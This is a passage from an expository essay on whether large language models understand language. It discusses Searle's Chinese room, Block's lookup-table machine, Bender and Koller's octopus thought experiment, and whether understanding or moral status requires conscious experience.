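Havlík (2023), in *Meaning and understanding in large language models*, denies that there is such a gap between form and meaning. Even to follow formal rules, a computer must identify each symbol and its position among the others, and he counts this as a minimal kind of meaning. This is weak support for his view, because the man in the room can also recognise a squiggle he has seen before without knowing that it means "hamburger".

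Searle's text supports both readings. He uses the Chinese room to argue that a formal program adds no intentionality, the property of being about something. Someone who isn't persuaded by the room therefore needs another reason to accept the general claim about symbols.

Neither reading includes the claim that understanding requires conscious experience. Searle links the two elsewhere, but *The Chinese Room Argument*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, notes that people who reject this link might hold that a program can create understanding without creating consciousness.

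### Block's lookup table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block describes a machine much simpler than Searle's room. Two people can type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour. Suppose a team of programmers lists every one in which the second speaker always replies sensibly, perhaps by deciding what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the judge's next sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with all three sentences typed so far, and so on.

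The machine can chat sensibly about anything for an hour, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". He compares it to Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once and does brilliantly against both by copying each one's moves against the other.

Block uses "intelligence" to mean thought or reason, but his argument also applies to understanding. It is a problem for Leyton-Brown and Shoham, who define understanding by the quality of a system's answers alone, because their definition implies that Block's machine understands everything anyone could ask it within the hour.

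Block says the machine's information processing isn't rich enough. He doesn't say that it lacks understanding because it lacks experience. He would call Martians intelligent even if their minds worked very differently from ours, and unlike Searle he thinks some symbol-manipulating systems are intelligent. His machine is therefore an argument against judging by behaviour alone, and gives no reason to think that experience is necessary. *Behaviorism and psychologism* disputes the argument about behaviour, and attributes the machine's lack of intelligence to its linguistic behaviour instead of its inner processes.

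We could expose Jones by removing one of the grandmasters, since he would have nobody to copy. Block's machine is harder to expose because the contamination is total, and no question within the hour is new to it. The programmers have already listed the conversations in which the judge invents a word or asks for a sum in base 9. A question about this morning's news needn't expose it either, because they could have given it the character of a castaway who has heard no news for 25 years.

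The judge could keep going after the hour is up. Block replies that the programmers could in principle prepare a big enough table for any test if they knew its maximum length in advance. He adds that people have limits too, since nobody could pass a test that lasted 500 years.

Nobody could build Block's machine in practice. Block supposes that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words and that an hour's conversation contains 100 of them. That makes 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. His argument needs only a machine that is logically possible, but this practical limit matters a great deal to anyone testing a real system.

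Even a test of addition can rule out a pure lookup table. There are 10¹⁰⁰ ordered pairs of numbers with up to 50 digits, and roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. A table with one entry per atom would cover only one pair in 10²⁰, so a single correct answer to a randomly chosen sum practically rules out a table of whole sums. A system that stores only the one-digit sums and carries correctly could give the answer, but it would be using a rule. Block also suggests a more realistic machine that combines a smaller table with conversational tricks. Changed conditions can expose this machine, because some questions will be missing from the table and the tricks won't work on all of them.

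The functional view can also explain why the impossible machine's sensible replies aren't evidence of functional understanding. The view requires success under new conditions, and the machine encounters none within the hour. But we can say this only because we know how the machine got its answers, so the functional view isn't purely about behaviour.

### The octopus and the bear

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller raised a different objection in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). In their thought experiment, two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. An octopus that is extremely good at finding statistical patterns taps into the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it learns to predict what one islander will say. Then it cuts the cable and takes that person's place.

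The octopus manages small talk, but then the other islander writes that a bear is attacking her and asks how to defend herself with some sticks. The octopus can't help, because it has no idea what bears or sticks are. Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between language and something outside it, such as what a speaker intends to communicate. They argue that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn that relation. Philosophers call this the problem of grounding, or how words get their connection to the world.

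The octopus has no contact with anything on land and has heard only two people talking. A language model has been trained on a vast number of conversations and plenty of advice about bears, so it may well give the islander a sensible answer. This undermines the prediction that she would realise the octopus wasn't a person. Bender and Koller can still say that the model doesn't know what a bear is, however good its advice, but then nothing it writes in a text conversation could count against their view.

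One reply is that text contains much of the world's structure, which a system can recover. In *Forms of Understanding in Artificial Intelligence*, Defays (2026) describes applying a technique for representing words to sequences of musical notes. The representations reflected the relations between pitches, although nothing in the method mentioned pitch. Defays also cites a language model trained only on text that drew a recognisable sheep using simple drawing commands. This is weaker evidence, because the training text may have included code for drawing animals. Defays credits language models with a weak form of referential understanding, but a critic could reply that a system can learn how notes relate to each other without any connection to sound.

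Chen and colleagues discuss another reply, which appeals to a word's history. We can refer to Napoleon without having met him because we learned his name from people who learned it from others, in a chain that leads back to him. The word "bear" in a language model's output may be connected to bears in the same way, through the people who wrote its training text. Some critics respond that reference also requires senses, or an intention to communicate.

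This sort of connection needn't affect performance. Chen and colleagues imagine an AI therapist that has learned about a patient called Alex. A second patient, also called Alex, is so similar that talking with her would have left the therapist in exactly the same internal state. We might say the therapist understands only the Alex it has met, but no test of what it can do would reveal the difference.

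A third reply is to give the system a camera. Many current models process pictures as well as text, and some control robots. A camera answers the octopus objection more directly, but it wouldn't satisfy Searle, who thinks it only supplies more symbols. It also wouldn't show that the system has experiences, since a robot could connect the word "bear" to bears without feeling anything when it sees one.

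### What experience might add

In *The Role of Consciousness in Grasping and Understanding* (2017), the philosopher David Bourget argues that experience does matter to understanding. Someone who sees no colours can believe that ripe tomatoes are red without grasping it. This could be because she can't draw all the conclusions from it that other people can, or because she lacks the relevant conscious experience. Bourget thinks the second explanation is more plausible.

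Chen and colleagues describe a person who knows that the Sun is 1,300,000 times the size of the Earth and then sees a scale model in which the Sun is a bowling ball and the Earth is a peppercorn. The model seems to give her a much deeper understanding, perhaps of a kind that a being without consciousness couldn't have.

Part of what she gains may be an ability to judge relative size. The figure compares volumes, so the Sun's diameter is only about 109 times the Earth's (the cube root of 1,300,000). Few people work this out, and someone who knows only the figure might picture the Earth as a speck of dust. After seeing the model, she might better guess how many Earths would fit side by side across the Sun. A transfer test could detect that improvement, and a computer could get the same answer from the figure without picturing anything.

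The harder case is an astronomer who could already answer every such question before she saw the model. Bourget's supporters can say that seeing it lets her grasp what she previously only knew, while defenders of the functional view can say that she has had a vivid experience but understands no more than before. No test of her answers can settle this, because both sides agree about what she can do.

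An intermediate position is that experience causes understanding without being part of it. A mother may tell her 13-year-old daughter that she doesn't know what love is, meaning that the girl hasn't experienced it yet. Chen and colleagues suggest that experiencing love might be the only way to build an inner model of it, but that the model itself constitutes the understanding. If there were another way to build the same model, a system could understand love without having felt it.

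People often understand things with no accompanying feeling, which counts against the view that understanding requires experience. We follow most of what others say without any sense of having grasped it, and tend to notice the feeling only when something puzzling becomes clear. A person who understands addition still understands it when asleep, as with Wittgenstein's number series. Havlík reports that the philosopher Anders Søgaard argues that consciousness isn't necessary for understanding language, because people can understand language unconsciously.

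These cases show that a person can understand something without feeling anything about it at that moment. But everyone in them is conscious at other times and learned what they know partly through experience, so the cases don't show that a being that never had any experiences could understand. Someone who agrees with Bourget could also say that the sleeper doesn't grasp addition while she is asleep, and only has the ability to grasp it when she wakes up.

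### Ability, consciousness and moral status

Defays reports that the philosopher David Chalmers distinguishes between being able to explain something, being able to use it, and having the experience of understanding it. Transfer tests can provide evidence of the first two. They don't establish the third, because a system that succeeds under new conditions might or might not feel anything. Conscious experience doesn't establish understanding either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a robot might be as conscious as a dog without understanding language.

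Whether a system has moral status is a further question. A being has moral status if its interests matter for their own sake, and on a widely held view this depends on whether it can suffer. We have to take a newborn baby's pain into account even though the baby can't add, whereas a system doesn't acquire interests by adding perfectly. Some philosophers also connect moral status with having goals or being able to reason, which would make a system's abilities more relevant, but a good score in arithmetic or medicine still wouldn't settle whether the system has moral status. Chen and colleagues warn that trying to build machines that understand through experience would raise the question of what we owe them.

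A lack of consciousness wouldn't by itself make a system unreliable under new conditions. If experience improves what a system can do, a system without it will fail at some tasks, and testers can look for those failures. Otherwise, lacking experience doesn't make the system less reliable. The doctor with the perplexing patient therefore doesn't need to know whether a model is conscious to look for evidence that it diagnoses unusual cases correctly. Her patient may also want to talk to someone who knows what it is like to be afraid, and a high diagnostic score can't show that the model does.
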